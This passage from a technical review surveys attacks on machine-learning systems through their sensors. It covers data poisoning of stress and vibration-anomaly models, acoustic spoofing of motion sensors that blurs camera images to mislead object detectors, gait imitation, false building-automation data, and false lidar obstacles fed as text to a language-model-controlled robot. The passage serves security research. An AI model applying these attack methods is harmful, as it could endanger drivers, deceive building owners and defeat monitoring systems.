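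In *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems*, Mithsara, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe earlier poisoning attacks on activity recognition that changed only the labels, for example from "walking" to "sitting", and left the sensor readings intact. Changing labels can damage a classifier as badly as falsifying readings, but the attacker needs access to the labelled dataset, and checking the sensors would not detect the attack.

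### Recordings of skin temperature and motion

Most attacks on wearables target motion sensors, but some public datasets include body temperature as well as motion. In the laboratory study for one of these, *WESAD (Wearable Stress and Affect Detection)*, 15 people wore devices on the chest and wrist. The devices recorded temperature and acceleration along with signals such as heartbeat, breathing and the skin's electrical conductance. Researchers use the data to train models that detect stress.

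*Trustworthy Stress Detection in Consumer Wearables* poisoned the training data of stress-detection models on WESAD and DEAP, two datasets of bodily signals. This severely degraded the performance of logistic regression, support vector machines and random forests. The study treats all the signals together, so it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve by warming the temperature sensor alone.

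Some evidence suggests that temperature matters to these models. In *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, Oliver and Dakshit (2025) trained classifiers on one WESAD signal and tested them on another. This worked well for temperature and some other signals, but poorly for acceleration. However, each person took part in only one session, so a model could partly be recognising the stage of the session. Skin temperature often drifts over an hour or two, and an attacker who shifted it might be misleading a model that never detected stress.

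Oliver and Dakshit found that clean accuracy on WESAD also depends heavily on whether the model was trained on data from the people it is tested on. An attack study that tests only people from the training data may therefore start from a higher clean accuracy than the model would reach for a new user.

PAMAP2 is another candidate because its three motion units also log temperature. It covers nine people and 18 activities. A search for attacks on it finds papers such as *Deep Adversarial Learning with Activity-Based User Discrimination Task for Human Activity Recognition* (2024), where "adversarial" means training two parts of a model against each other, not falsifying sensor readings.

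### Whether a real sensor could produce the altered readings

A gradient attack on a motion recording may raise one value and lower the next, a fiftieth of a second later, with a different pattern on each axis. Producing these changes with sound would require precise timing. In the laboratory experiments on bare chips, attackers who could watch the output kept digital accelerometers reporting a chosen waveform for only a second or two. *TPatch* (2024) adds that the false signal drifts from the intended one unless the attacker follows the sensor's readings in real time, which can be difficult when the sensor is in a moving car.

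This objection is serious for an attacker who uses a loudspeaker, but not for one who has taken over the device or its network link. Kurniawan and colleagues assume a hacked ankle device, and Chathoth and Lee assume that the attacker intercepts the data before transmission. Their results apply to attackers with that kind of access, whose main obstacle is any check the receiving system makes on the data.

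The objection is also weaker for slow temperature averages than for motion. In the occupancy model, raising any reading in the ten-minute window raises the mean and therefore the score, so the gradient has the same sign for all 60 readings. The most effective change is a constant offset, which a fan heater can roughly produce. A motion classifier that depends on the exact order of rises and falls is much harder to mislead with such a crude change.

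Some researchers have tried to make false signals less noticeable, but this does not necessarily make them easier to produce. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) points out that standard attacks leave obvious artefacts in time series. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that many methods add shapes like square waves, so they confined their changes to high frequencies and short sections of the recording. This may hide the changes from a person looking at a graph, but the low-pass filter in a real sensor is designed to remove fast fluctuations, so an attacker who works through the sensor could lose the part of the signal that fools the model.

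Physical limits can greatly reduce the effect of an attack. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) altered the recorded path of a vehicle to mislead a model that predicts where it will go next. The model's average error on unaltered paths was 0.115 metres. Altering the recorded positions directly, within set limits, raised the error to 4.045 metres, about 35 times as much, but the altered paths required an average acceleration of more than 3 g and turns with a radius below 5 centimetres. Altering the vehicle's control inputs instead produced an error of 1.03 metres. Also constraining the vehicle's future positions reduced this to 0.25 metres, about twice the error on unaltered paths.

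*Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) reached a similar conclusion for systems that detect people's movements from changes in Wi-Fi signals. Attacks succeeded less often when their changes to the data had to follow patterns that radio waves can produce, and the researchers warn that unrestricted digital attacks may overstate the danger. But they tested even the restricted attacks by editing recorded data, not by transmitting signals, so attacks from an actual transmitter might succeed less often.

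A stricter method checks each successful attack against the whole processing chain. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) does this for a classifier that helps align equipment in a particle accelerator. When an altered input fools the model, the researchers reconstruct the signal behind it and count the attack only if that signal is possible under their assumptions. They report the model's accuracy with and without this check. The accuracy with the check may be too high, because a better search could find possible signals that fool the model but that the attack missed.

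Attackers can also make use of physical consistency. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), detectors reject data altered without regard to the relationships between sensors, so some recent attacks search only for changes that preserve those relationships. This is the machine-learning equivalent of the attack on power grids, in which the false readings are consistent with one another and leave the residual unchanged. The attacker has fewer changes to choose from, but each is harder to detect. The same study found no measurement of how much a strict physical law, such as the rule that people who enter an area either stay or leave, reduces the attacker's options.

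## Experiments with a real signal, a real sensor and a trained model

An attacker who can falsify a sensor's readings may still be unable to control a trained model's output. Xiao and colleagues give two reasons in their 2025 survey. First, models can tolerate noise and partial corruption because the rest of the input often contains enough information for a correct answer. Second, the path from readings to output is so complex that an attacker can't easily tell which false readings would produce the output they want. Most signal attacks don't give the attacker enough control to overcome this. For example, an attacker can use ultrasound to make a microphone record a spoken command, but the recording doesn't easily pass a model that checks who is speaking.

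The same survey makes an exception for attackers who use the model's own weaknesses to choose their signal. Sometimes researchers find such a weakness by hand. In one case, object detectors mistook tiny groups of lidar points for objects, so an attacker had to fake only a few points. More often, researchers treat the attack as a search:

choose s to minimise J(h(s), y*).

Here s describes the physical signal, h(s) is the resulting sensor reading, and J is the loss for the attacker's target output y*. A gradient attack on recorded data can change the readings to almost anything within a set limit, but this search can reach only readings that the sensor can produce. An attacker who doesn't know the model's internals can vary s and watch the output.

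Xiao and colleagues base their argument mainly on cameras, microphones and lidars, whose raw data are hard to interpret without a learned model. An occupancy model that uses a thermometer is much easier to understand, since anybody can guess that a warmer reading will make the office look occupied. Few experiments have tested the argument with a real signal, a real sensor and a trained model, and most of them involve motion sensors.

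### Sound, a camera and an object detector

Many cameras contain motion sensors to compensate for shaking. When an accelerometer or gyroscope registers a movement, the camera's stabiliser shifts the lens, the image sensor or the finished picture in the opposite direction. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used sound to make the motion sensors register movements that had not happened. The stabiliser corrected for these movements and blurred otherwise sharp pictures. The researchers gave the blurred pictures to object detectors, models that find and label the objects in an image.

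The blur follows from the false reading by simple geometry. Suppose the gyroscope falsely reports that the camera is rolling around its line of sight at a rate ω. During the exposure time T, the stabiliser turns the picture by an angle

β = ωT.

If the false rate is 0.5 radians per second and the exposure lasts a fiftieth of a second, the rotation angle β is 0.01 radians, or just over half a degree. A point 1,000 pixels from the centre then smears across about 10 pixels, while the centre stays sharp. A false sideways acceleration a produces a straight smear of length f·a·T²/(2u), where f is the focal length, T is the exposure time and u is the distance to the object.

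The search therefore covers only four numbers: a false acceleration along each of three axes and a false rate of roll. Ji and colleagues assumed that the attacker can see the detector's labels and confidence scores but not its internals. They used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on earlier ones, to find blurs that hid an object, created a false one or changed a label. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues still described this kind of search as a popular method.

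The researchers first simulated the blur on 200 images from each of two collections of driving scenes. They tested five detectors, including one from Baidu's Apollo self-driving software, and in every attempt they found a blur that hid the object. In 87.9 per cent of attempts, they could make a detector report a false object from a set of relevant classes, such as cars, people and stop signs. When the false object had to belong to one particular class, the average success rate fell to between 17 and 46 per cent, depending on the detector and the images. The rate also varied widely by class. With the detector Faster R-CNN on one image collection, it was 89 per cent for cars and 3 per cent for stop signs.

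For the physical test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car, with a loudspeaker about 10 cm from the phone, and drove at 20 to 30 km/h. In each place, they took a clear picture, searched for a suitable blur on a remote server and then played the corresponding sound. Once the signal was stable, they recorded five seconds of video and later ran Faster R-CNN on it. The table shows the share of frames in which each attack succeeded.

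| Goal | City lane | City crossroads | Tunnel | Campus road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | Person, 98.1% | Car, 100% | Car, 100% | Car, 95.2% |
| Create an object | Truck, 17.1% | Bus, 75.7% | Truck, 43.9% | Person, 37.9% |
| Change a label | Car to bus, 81.4% | Car to boat, 54.4% | Traffic light to person, 15.0% | Car to person, 21.7% |

The average success rates are 98.3 per cent for hiding objects, 43.7 per cent for creating them and 43.1 per cent for changing their labels. These figures cover 1,800 frames, but consecutive frames look much alike, so the evidence is closer to 12 independent attempts. The detector also ran after the drive, and no vehicle acted on its output. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attack the built-in cameras of a real self-driving car, and that their simulation assumes an ideal stabiliser.

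Hiding an object may need little knowledge of the detector. When the researchers applied blur in an image editor without any search, a medium horizontal blur was enough to hide one car. Creating a particular object is harder because the blurred pixels have to resemble it.

### Blur with and without a matching patch

*TPatch*, which members of the same laboratory presented in August 2023, allows a more direct test of whether an attack needs guidance from the model. The researchers used sound to blur the images from a phone camera on a small self-driving test vehicle as it approached a stop sign. They chose a blur that was easy to produce instead of searching for one that suited the scene. Even in the most successful 150 consecutive frames, this blur alone hid the sign in only about five (3.3 per cent).

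They then attached a printed patch to the sign, with a pattern optimised to mislead the detector only when this kind of blur was present. With both the patch and the blur, the detector missed the sign in all 150 frames.

The difference supports the argument that sensor attacks work much better when they are tailored to the model's weaknesses. But the researchers suggest that the patch also damages the features a detector uses to recognise a stop sign, so it may have contributed to the result independently of the blur. In their simulations, they controlled for this by counting an attempt only if the patch was harmless in a sharp picture. Under this rule, 88.4 per cent of attempts to hide an object and 91.9 per cent of attempts to create one succeeded.

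The attacker doesn't need to know exactly which detector the victim uses. Patches optimised for one of three detectors hid the sign from the other two in an average of 98.3 per cent of frames. The choice of detector mattered more for creating a false stop sign. The success rate was 86.4 per cent on the detector the patch was optimised for and 64.2 per cent on the others.

*TPatch* also deals with the timing problem that makes steady false readings hard to maintain. It uses a false motion that swings back and forth, chosen to blur each exposure in almost the same way even if the timing drifts. Distance still limited the attack. With a transmitter at the roadside, attacks meant to hide the sign succeeded in all of the best 50 consecutive frames at up to 6 metres, but in only 70 per cent at 7 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover the 12 metres within reach of such a transmitter in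 less than a second, whereas 50 frames take almost two seconds to record. A transmitter hidden inside the car would stay within range.

### A fan fault that became a normal state

In the camera experiments, the learned model receives pictures, not the motion readings themselves. In *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector*, Ino, Yoshida and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that learns directly from an accelerometer. The model detects when a machine starts to vibrate abnormally.

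The researchers glued two identical cooling fans together and put one accelerometer on top. A small weight on a blade made one fan vibrate abnormally. They treated vibration as normal when only the unaltered fan was turning and as a fault when only the weighted fan was turning. Software converted each eight-second window of readings into a frequency spectrum, which shows how strongly the fan vibrates at each frequency. The weight added one clear peak to the spectrum.

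The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input, here from 800 values to 10, and then reconstructs an approximation of it. An autoencoder trained only on normal vibration reconstructs normal spectra well and unfamiliar ones badly. The system reports a fault if the reconstruction error e(x) for a spectrum x exceeds a threshold θ.

A factory's floor, mountings and neighbouring machines may cause vibrations that were absent when the developer trained the model. The system in this experiment is therefore designed to learn after installation, on a small device beside the machine. It computes

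y = G(xα + b)β,

where x is the input, y the reconstruction and G a simple nonlinear function. The weights α and b keep their initial values, and training changes only β. The device can update β for each new spectrum without storing the old ones, which takes far less memory and computing power than ordinary training. In the experiment, a PC did these calculations.

One small network may be unable to learn several normal states, such as a machine's slow and fast modes. The system can therefore contain several sub-models, each a separate autoencoder. A drift detector decides when to add one. It keeps a running average C of the recent spectra, which it updates with each new spectrum x:

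C ← (N·C + x)/(N + 1),

where N is the number of spectra already in the average. If C moves too far from the average of the training data, the system starts a new sub-model and trains it on the current readings. When the system later checks the machine, it uses the sub-model with the smallest error and reports a normal state if

min(e₁(x), e₂(x), …) ≤ θ.

The researchers attacked the system during its training phase, while the user would be running the machine in its normal modes:

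1. The system learned the vibration of the unaltered fan, which became its first sub-model.
2. While that fan kept turning, the researchers directed sound at the accelerometer. The false readings contained a peak like the one that the weight caused.
3. The running average moved away from the training data. The drift detector registered the change, and the system trained a second sub-model on the false readings.
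4. The researchers switched off the sound and ended the training phase.
5. The system correctly accepted the unaltered fan as normal. It then also accepted the weighted fan, because the second sub-model could reconstruct its spectrum.

Without the attack, the same system with the same threshold reported the fault.

The drift detector made this possible because it measures only how much the readings have changed. It can't distinguish a new mode of operation from a fault or a false signal, and during the training phase the system assumes that the machine is healthy. The mistake becomes permanent because the system uses the smallest error from any of its sub-models. If the threshold is 3 and the first sub-model has an error of 5 on the fault, that error alone would raise an alarm. An error of 1 from the second sub-model prevents the alarm, however well the first has learned. With a fixed threshold,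 each new sub-model can make the system accept more readings but never fewer.

The attack left the first sub-model intact, so the system still worked on the healthy fan and the user would have no reason to suspect anything. Ino and colleagues had already poisoned a simpler, single-model version, so the attack doesn't depend on drift detection. But separate sub-models let the system learn the false state without overwriting the true one.

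The researchers imitated a real fault, which the system learned to accept, so they did not need to search for a weakness in the autoencoder's weights. The complex path from readings to output gave little protection, because the attacker wanted the model to learn a familiar physical pattern, not respond to an unusual one. The pattern was also easy to imitate, since the false signal had to produce only one peak of about the right height in the right place.

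The experiment's simplicity limits how far its results apply to real factories. It used one pair of fans, one fault and one axis of a single three-axis accelerometer. Ino and colleagues set the error threshold by hand and call it provisional. A lower threshold might have exposed the fault, because the false vibration was similar but not identical to the real one. They report one successful demonstration, with no success rate over repeated attempts. A real attacker would have to know in advance which fault to hide and be near the sensor while the system was training. A fault that changes many parts of the spectrum would probably be harder to imitate with sound.

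### Imitating another person's walk

Some systems use motion sensors in a phone or wearable to check whether the person walking is its owner. An attacker can try to fool them by walking like the owner. This is in-band injection, since the sensors correctly measure the attacker's movement but the classifier attributes it to the owner.

Early attempts to imitate another person's walk had little success. *Treadmill Assisted Gait Spoofing (TAGS)* (Kumar, Isik and Phoha, 2020) describes a 2011 study in which seven people practised a target's walk, one of them for about 60 hours over six weeks. Some came to look almost like the target, but their sensor data remained very different. They found it hard to control several aspects of their walk at once, and some got worse with more practice. In a 2017 study, people trained in imitating body language also failed.

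Kumar and colleagues used data from a 2015 experiment in which an imitator walked on a treadmill while the researchers compared features of the imitator's motion readings with those of the target. The imitator then received feedback on what to change, such as speed or step length. The aim was to match these features, so the imitator did not need to look like the target. One person imitated 18 others this way, using recordings of how they walked.

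In 2020, the researchers tested these imitations on six types of classifier. They trained the classifiers on data from an accelerometer, a gyroscope, a magnetometer and a derived measure of orientation, in all 15 combinations. Each user's model used its own set of 30 features, which were not the ones used to train the imitator. The table shows the share of ten-second windows in which the classifiers accepted the wrong person, averaged over the combinations.

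| Classifier | Other people walking normally | Imitator after treadmill training |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes network | 8% | 28% |
| Nearest neighbours | 2% | 41% |
| Logistic regression | 2% | 22% |
| Multilayer perceptron (a neural network) | 3% | 21% |
| Random forest | 6% | 21% |
| Support vector machine | 3% | 21% |
| Average | 4% | 26% |

The nearest-neighbours classifier, which compares each window with the most similar training examples, had the lowest overall error in ordinary use but was the easiest to fool by imitation. A developer who tested the classifiers only on people walking normally would have chosen it without seeing this weakness.

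Using more sensors did not help either. The average share of false acceptances rose from 4 to 24 per cent with the accelerometer alone, and from 2 to 24 per cent with all four types of data. Sound at one frequency may disturb one motion sensor but not another, whereas a person who changes their walk changes the readings of every sensor they carry. Checking whether the sensors disagree would not reveal the attack, because they all measure the same real movement.

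Knowing which features the classifiers use may make the attack more effective. In 2015, when the imitator and the classifiers were trained on the same features, the classifiers accepted 38 per cent of the imitator's windows on average. With the 2020 design and the same kind of accelerometer data, they accepted 23 per cent. However, the 2020 design also used more features and chose them separately for each user, so the difference doesn't show how much the attacker's knowledge mattered.

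These figures are for single windows. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a car could require five matching windows in a row before it unlocks. If the windows were independent, an imitator accepted in 26 per cent of windows would pass about 0.1 per cent of the time (0.26⁵). The real owner, whom the classifiers rejected in 11 per cent of windows, would pass only about 56 per cent of the time (0.89⁵). But successive windows overlap, and an imitator who matches one may well match the next, so imitators would pass more often than calculated here.

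The study's main weakness is that only one person did the imitating, and someone else might be much better or worse at it. All the users also carried the phone in the same pocket and position, which is more uniform than everyday use. In *GaitSpoofNet*, Mohamed, Salah and colleagues (2026) describe acceleration signals as difficult to spoof without reproducing a person's exact pattern of forces. The treadmill results suggest that a rougher imitation is sometimes enough, since the imitator trained on only five features. Mohamed and colleagues tested models that use camera images, so their results don't show how exact an imitation of acceleration signals must be. They still cite the 2015 and 2020 studies for treadmill imitation.

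The imitator in the 2020 tests had no information about the classifiers, yet fooled them in about a quarter of windows. As in the fan experiment, the attacker could copy a genuine example of the target class instead of looking for a weakness in the model. The argument that learned models resist sensor attacks is therefore stronger for signals that distort a reading than for those that reproduce something the model has learned to recognise. It still partly holds for imitation, because the classifiers rejected most of the windows.

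### False motion in a headset

Extended-reality headsets, which show virtual objects to the wearer, estimate their own position and orientation from cameras and motion sensors. In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used sound to falsify the motion readings of a Microsoft HoloLens 2 and traced the effects through to the display.

They first tested two open-source pose-estimation programs by adding false readings to recordings. A moderate constant error in the acceleration caused ORB-SLAM3 to misplace the headset by 1 to 2 metres at the end of a short walk. With a larger error, the camera and motion data no longer matched, so the program lost tracking and reset the position to its starting point. The other program, OpenVINS, has no such reset, and its error grew until virtual objects flew out of view. The effect of the same kind of false reading therefore depended on how each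 program handles a loss of tracking.

For the physical experiment, the researchers put the headset on a remote-controlled car and played a tone nearby. When the car moved and then stopped, the headset's estimated position jumped back to the origin in more than 90 per cent of attempts. They saw no effect in this test while the headset stood still, perhaps because its software filtered out the false signal as noise. But in a separate demonstration, a virtual keyboard drifted up and down in front of a stationary user. In another, a virtual wall that should have stayed in one place moved with the headset and blocked the view.

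Both open-source programs calculate the pose from geometry and the laws of motion, not with a classifier learned from labelled examples. Microsoft doesn't publish the HoloLens software, so the experiment can't show whether a learned component played a part in its response. *Siren Song* is good evidence that sound can get past sensor fusion in a commercial product, but not that it can mislead a trained model. Unlike the HoloLens, a Meta Quest 3 headset showed no obvious response to the same range of sounds, possibly because of its casing or the position of its sensors.

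### No comparable experiment with a thermometer

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that physically falsifies a thermometer's readings and measures the effect on a trained classifier's output. A small or little-known study may exist, but the best-known physical attacks on thermometers targeted systems that don't use a trained model. Tu and colleagues, for example, overheated an infant incubator whose controller follows fixed rules.

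The nearest case involves a thermal camera, which produces an image from infrared radiation. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in object detectors that work on such images, with an object at a controlled temperature as the trigger. In digital tests on standard datasets, up to 98.21 per cent of attempts succeeded. The researchers also tried the attack with a real thermal camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park.

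This experiment combines a physical temperature signal with a trained model, but it differs from spoofing a room thermometer in two ways. The attacker must first corrupt the detector's training, whereas someone who warms a thermometer needs no access to the model. The detector also uses shapes and contrasts in an image with thousands of temperature values, while an occupancy model may receive a single average. Success against the detector therefore doesn't show how an occupancy model would respond to a reading a few degrees too high.

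In their survey, Xiao and colleagues also identify heat as an unexplored means of out-of-band injection. Many amplifiers and other analogue circuits drift with temperature, so heat could in principle falsify the readings of a sensor that measures something else. They found no attack that does this, and explain that heat is difficult to send over a distance and slow to take effect. These obstacles matter much less to an attacker who can use a fan heater right next to a wall thermometer.

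The missing experiment would not require special equipment. Researchers could warm or cool an ordinary wall thermometer, feed its readings to a trained occupancy classifier and record how large an error it takes to change the output, and how long the error must last. They would also need to run the classifier without an attack on days with sunshine, open windows and changes in heating, because those conditions alone might cause mistakes that change its output.

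## Simulations of complete systems: buildings, power forecasts and robots

When a model's output controls a heater or a motor, it also changes what the sensor measures next. A false reading can therefore affect decisions long after the attacker has stopped, or the system may correct the error by itself. Experiments on recorded data can't show either effect, because the recording stays the same whatever the model decides. Some researchers also simulate the building or robot, so that each decision can change the next reading.

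### A thermostat that reads 1 °C too high

Suppose a thermostat tries to keep an office at 22 °C. Every ten minutes, it heats or cools the room by a quarter of the difference between the target and its reading. If d is the room's true distance from the target and b is the false amount in the reading, then

d_next = d − 0.25(d + b) = 0.75d − 0.25b.

The room starts at 22 °C, and an attacker makes the sensor read 1 °C too high. The room cools to 21.75 °C after ten minutes and 21.18 °C after an hour, and eventually settles at 21 °C. The sensor then reads exactly 22 °C, so the thermostat stops adjusting. The room is now 1 °C too cold, but someone who looks only at the thermostat's display will see nothing wrong.

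When the attack ends, each ten-minute step multiplies the error d by 0.75, so it shrinks toward zero, and after an hour the room is back at 21.82 °C. If the thermostat instead changed the temperature by 2.5 times the difference, the factor would be −1.5, and the error would change sign and grow with every correction. Ordinary sensor noise would set off the same swings, so the owner would have to replace such a thermostat even without an attacker.

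Holding the reading at 23 °C does more damage than adding 1 °C to it, although both attacks initially report the same temperature. A fixed reading doesn't fall as the room cools, so the thermostat keeps lowering the temperature by 1.5 °C an hour until the cooling system reaches its limit.

A learned model can make an error permanent. Suppose the occupancy model from the earlier example, z = −4 + 0.5(T − 18) + 3M, sets the thermostat's target to 22 °C for "occupied" and 18 °C for "empty". The model gets T from a second, accurate thermometer. As before, somebody is working in the office, with T = 22 and M = 0.8, so the score is 0.4, just enough for "occupied". The attacker then adds 1 °C to the thermostat's reading. After an hour, the room has cooled to 21.18 °C and the score is just below zero, so the model outputs "empty" and the target falls to 18 °C.

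If the attacker stops now, the room settles at 18 °C, where the score is −1.6. Even constant movement would raise the score only to −1, so the office stays cold until somebody overrides the system. Falsifying the temperature by one degree has led to a real error of four degrees. This design would also fail without an attacker, because anybody arriving at an 18 °C office would get no extra heating. An engineer would probably notice such an obvious flaw, but might miss a milder one.

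### False temperatures under fixed control rules

Cash, Morales-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *On False Data Injection Attack against Building Automation Systems*, simulated two kinds of false temperature reading in a cooling system. The system has fans, a water pump and a chiller, and keeps a space of 29,750 cubic metres at 22 °C. Without an attack, it used 1,303.70 kWh between 7 am and 7 pm in a simulation based on weather data for a July day in Orlando, Florida. In one attack, the room sensor read 1 °C too high for those 12 hours. In the other, it reported a constant 22.005 °C, just above the target.

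Cash and colleagues conclude that both attacks raised energy use significantly. But they show the added energy only in charts, with scales up to 2,000 kWh, and give no exact figures to compare with the baseline.

An error of five thousandths of a degree can matter because many building controllers add up past errors and cool harder as the sum grows. Normally the room cools, the error changes sign and the sum shrinks, but if the reading is stuck just above the target, the sum keeps growing at a speed that depends on the controller's settings. Cash and colleagues describe their false inputs as very hard to detect, and a range check would accept 22.005 °C. However, a real room's temperature varies over 12 hours, so a check for readings that never change would probably catch the second attack.

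In a separate test on real Siemens equipment, the researchers found that with access to the wiring between a wall sensor and its controller, they could replace the temperature readings in transit. They did not run a real building on the false readings. The simulated cooling follows fixed rules, and the study's only learned model is meant to detect tampering from the timing of messages.

False temperatures can also cause harm that the occupants don't feel. *Sensor Attacks and Resilient Defense on HVAC Systems for Energy Market Signal Tracking* (Tian, Sun and Qiao, 2023) simulates a building that adjusts its power use to requests from the electricity grid. Every 30 seconds, the building's controller predicts temperature and power use, then chooses the airflow that should bring power use closest to the request. This method is called model predictive control. The predictions come from equations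 for heat flow, not from a model trained on data.

The simulated attacker falsified the temperatures of the room and its supply air, choosing values that would push power use as far as possible from the requested level. The values also had to pass an established set of fault rules, one of which requires the supply air to be cooler than the room. As in the attack on power grids, the false values were consistent with each other and triggered no alarm. The typical difference between requested and actual power rose from 0.92 to 9.76 kW. A controller that allowed for false readings within the rules' tolerances reduced it to 2.64 kW.

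The room stayed close to its target of 24 °C, so its occupants would have had little reason to complain, but the owner could lose the right to sell the building's flexibility on the energy market. Tian and colleagues mention that somebody could disturb a sensor with a heater or an ice bag. These methods would hardly be precise enough to coordinate two false temperatures every 30 seconds, so their optimised attack is more realistic for someone with access to the network.

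A building can take much longer to recover from an attack than the attack lasted. *Development of a hardware-In-the-Loop (HIL) testbed for cyber-physical security in smart buildings* (2022) describes a test that combined real equipment with a simulated building. The experimenters raised the supply-air temperature target to 95 °F (35 °C) for one hour. The room, normally at 75 °F (24 °C), warmed to 80 °F (27 °C) and took about three more hours to return to normal. They changed a target rather than a sensor reading, but heat let in by a false reading would also take time to remove.

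### False occupancy and a learned anomaly detector

Some buildings adjust their cooling and ventilation to the number of people in each zone. *BIoTA* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) searched for false sensor data that would make such a building waste energy while passing its fixed checks. These checks require that no zone exceeds its capacity and that the zone counts add up to the number of people who entered the building. Temperature and carbon dioxide readings must also be consistent with the reported occupancy. An attacker can therefore falsify which zones people are in but can't add people to the total.

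In one example, the attacker makes 17 of the 18 people in one zone appear to be in the entrance area. The controller cuts the airflow to the crowded zone by more than 90 per cent, and carbon dioxide there rises from 1,000 to 1,282 parts per million. The building's energy use rises by about 3 per cent, from 79.69 to 82.23 kWh.

An attacker who controls the sensors of only one zone can't raise energy use, because falsifying that zone's readings would make the total number of people wrong. In a simulation of a four-zone commercial building, based on about a year of occupancy data, an attacker who controlled all four zones could raise the cost by up to $304. Controlling the entrance and the laboratory allowed an increase of $192, but controlling the entrance and another zone allowed only $3. These are rough estimates, since the study gives a larger increase for one pair of zones ($19.47) than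 for the same pair plus a third ($17.14), and more access can't make the best possible attack worse.

In *SHATTER* (2023), Haque, Ngouen and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, examined a home with a learned anomaly detector. They used the ARAS dataset, which records 27 activities minute by minute over a month in two homes with two residents each. The simulated controller uses fixed equations to calculate how much cooling and fresh air each room needs, based on who is in the room, what they are doing and which appliances are on. Cooling the kitchen for one person's most intensive activity costs 2.69 cents a minute, about 20 times as much as cooling the bedroom.

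The detector learns the residents' habits by grouping normal combinations of arrival time and length of stay for each person and room. If someone usually enters the bathroom at 2 pm and stays for 20 to 30 minutes, a reported stay of two hours would raise an alarm. The attacker knows the home, the controller and the detector, and can change the data on occupancy, temperature, carbon dioxide and appliances. The attacker falsely reports that residents are in rooms that are expensive to cool, and changes their reported location before the length of stay would raise an alarm.

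The researchers tested two standard methods of grouping the recorded stays: DBSCAN, which leaves out isolated points as noise, and k-means, which assigns every stay to a group. The table gives the monthly energy cost under attack. Without an attack, House A's energy cost was $244.69.

| Check the attack has to pass | Detector's training data the attacker has | House A, dollars | House B, dollars |
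|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | None needed | 775.83 | 518.50 |
| DBSCAN detector | All | 549.58 | 299.69 |
| DBSCAN detector | Half | 461.01 | 132.95 |
| K-means detector | All | 745.04 | 454.61 |
| K-means detector | Half | 361.15 | 434.09 |

The attacks designed only for the fixed rules added the most cost, but the learned detectors flagged 60 to 100 per cent of them. In House A, an attacker who knew all the training data and had to get past DBSCAN could add 305 dollars instead of 531, which is 43 per cent less. K-means reduced the added cost by only 6 per cent.

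K-means had looked like the better detector in an ordinary test, scoring higher for three of the four residents, but the attacks in that test were crude and far from normal behaviour. K-means also includes unusual stays in its groups, so the groups cover more combinations and leave a careful attacker more freedom. An ordinary test had also failed to reveal the weakness of the best gait classifier.

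Attacks could cost more than the table shows, because the search plans only ten minutes at a time. Planning a whole day at once would take too much computing time. In House B, a simpler method that always chose the most expensive room produced a costlier attack that evaded DBSCAN, at $307.06.

The learned model in *SHATTER* is a detector trained on habits, and it only limits what the attacker can report. The experiment shows that such a detector can accept false behaviour that looks habitual. Fixed equations set the cooling from the false reports, so the experiment doesn't test whether false readings can mislead a learned controller.

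The controller is also vulnerable because it follows the residents so closely. Haque and colleagues estimate that it saves about 48 per cent compared with a standard controller in House A. Based on that figure, the standard controller would cost around 470 dollars a month without an attack, so the attack that gets past DBSCAN more than cancels the saving.

An attacker who could also switch on appliances in rooms where the residents wouldn't notice could add another $124.93 a month in House A. When the attacker had access to the sensors in only two of the four zones, this extra amount fell to $33.74.

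The researchers also built a model of the home at one twenty-fourth of its size, with light bulbs in place of people and appliances. For an hour, they rewrote its sensor messages so that both residents appeared to be cooking. The controller cooled the kitchen, the occupied rooms became warmer, and energy use rose by 78 per cent. The test used real air and heat, but a small, poorly insulated box behaves differently from a house.

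### False obstacles for a robot controlled by a language model

A robot's next reading depends on where it has just moved. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a small error at one step can change the next observation and grow over a long task. Some robots now use a language model to choose their movements, and the model receives the sensor readings as text.

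In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested false obstacles on such a system. The software for a small wheeled robot groups 360 lidar distances into eight directions and describes each direction in words, such as "clear" or "close". It adds this description to the language model's instructions, and the model returns a command to move forward, turn left or stop. The attacker replaces the lidar data before the software converts it into words.

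When all directions were clear, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash moved the robot forward. Dorzhiev then ran three false scans 30 times each:

- An obstacle directly ahead made the robot turn left.
- Obstacles in all eight directions made it stop.
- Obstacles everywhere except directly ahead also made it stop, although the way forward was clear.

The attack produced the intended command in all 90 runs. But each scan stayed the same from run to run and the model's random sampling was turned off, so the evidence is closer to three cases than to 90. Dorzhiev tested false obstacles on only one language model. Other models might respond differently, since five models tested separately with false text commands differed widely in which attacks they resisted.

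Turning away from an obstacle is the right response if the obstacle is real. A simple fixed rule would probably do the same, but the study doesn't compare the model with one. Dorzhiev says the attack's complete success was to be expected, because nothing in the system checks the description against other sensors or earlier readings. The third scan reveals more about the model, which apparently treated the robot as boxed in when most directions were blocked.

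The same access would also have let the attacker send commands straight to the motors, but false obstacles are harder to notice afterwards because the logs show a reasonable response to the sensor readings. Dorzhiev assumes the common default configuration of the robot software, in which messages are not authenticated, and turning authentication on would stop this attacker.

The experiment also left out most of the feedback, because it used no live sensor data from the simulated surroundings. Turning left didn't change the next scan, so the experiment can't show whether the robot would get lost, recover or hit something after a series of wrong turns.

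Unlike a numerical classifier, this language model receives descriptions of the distances instead of the measurements themselves. As with a decision tree, a false distance can affect the output only if it crosses the threshold between two descriptions. If the software used only "clear" and "close", there would be 256 possible descriptions of the surroundings. A tester could try them all, but would have to repeat the tests after changing the model or the wording of its instructions.

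### False readings of electricity demand

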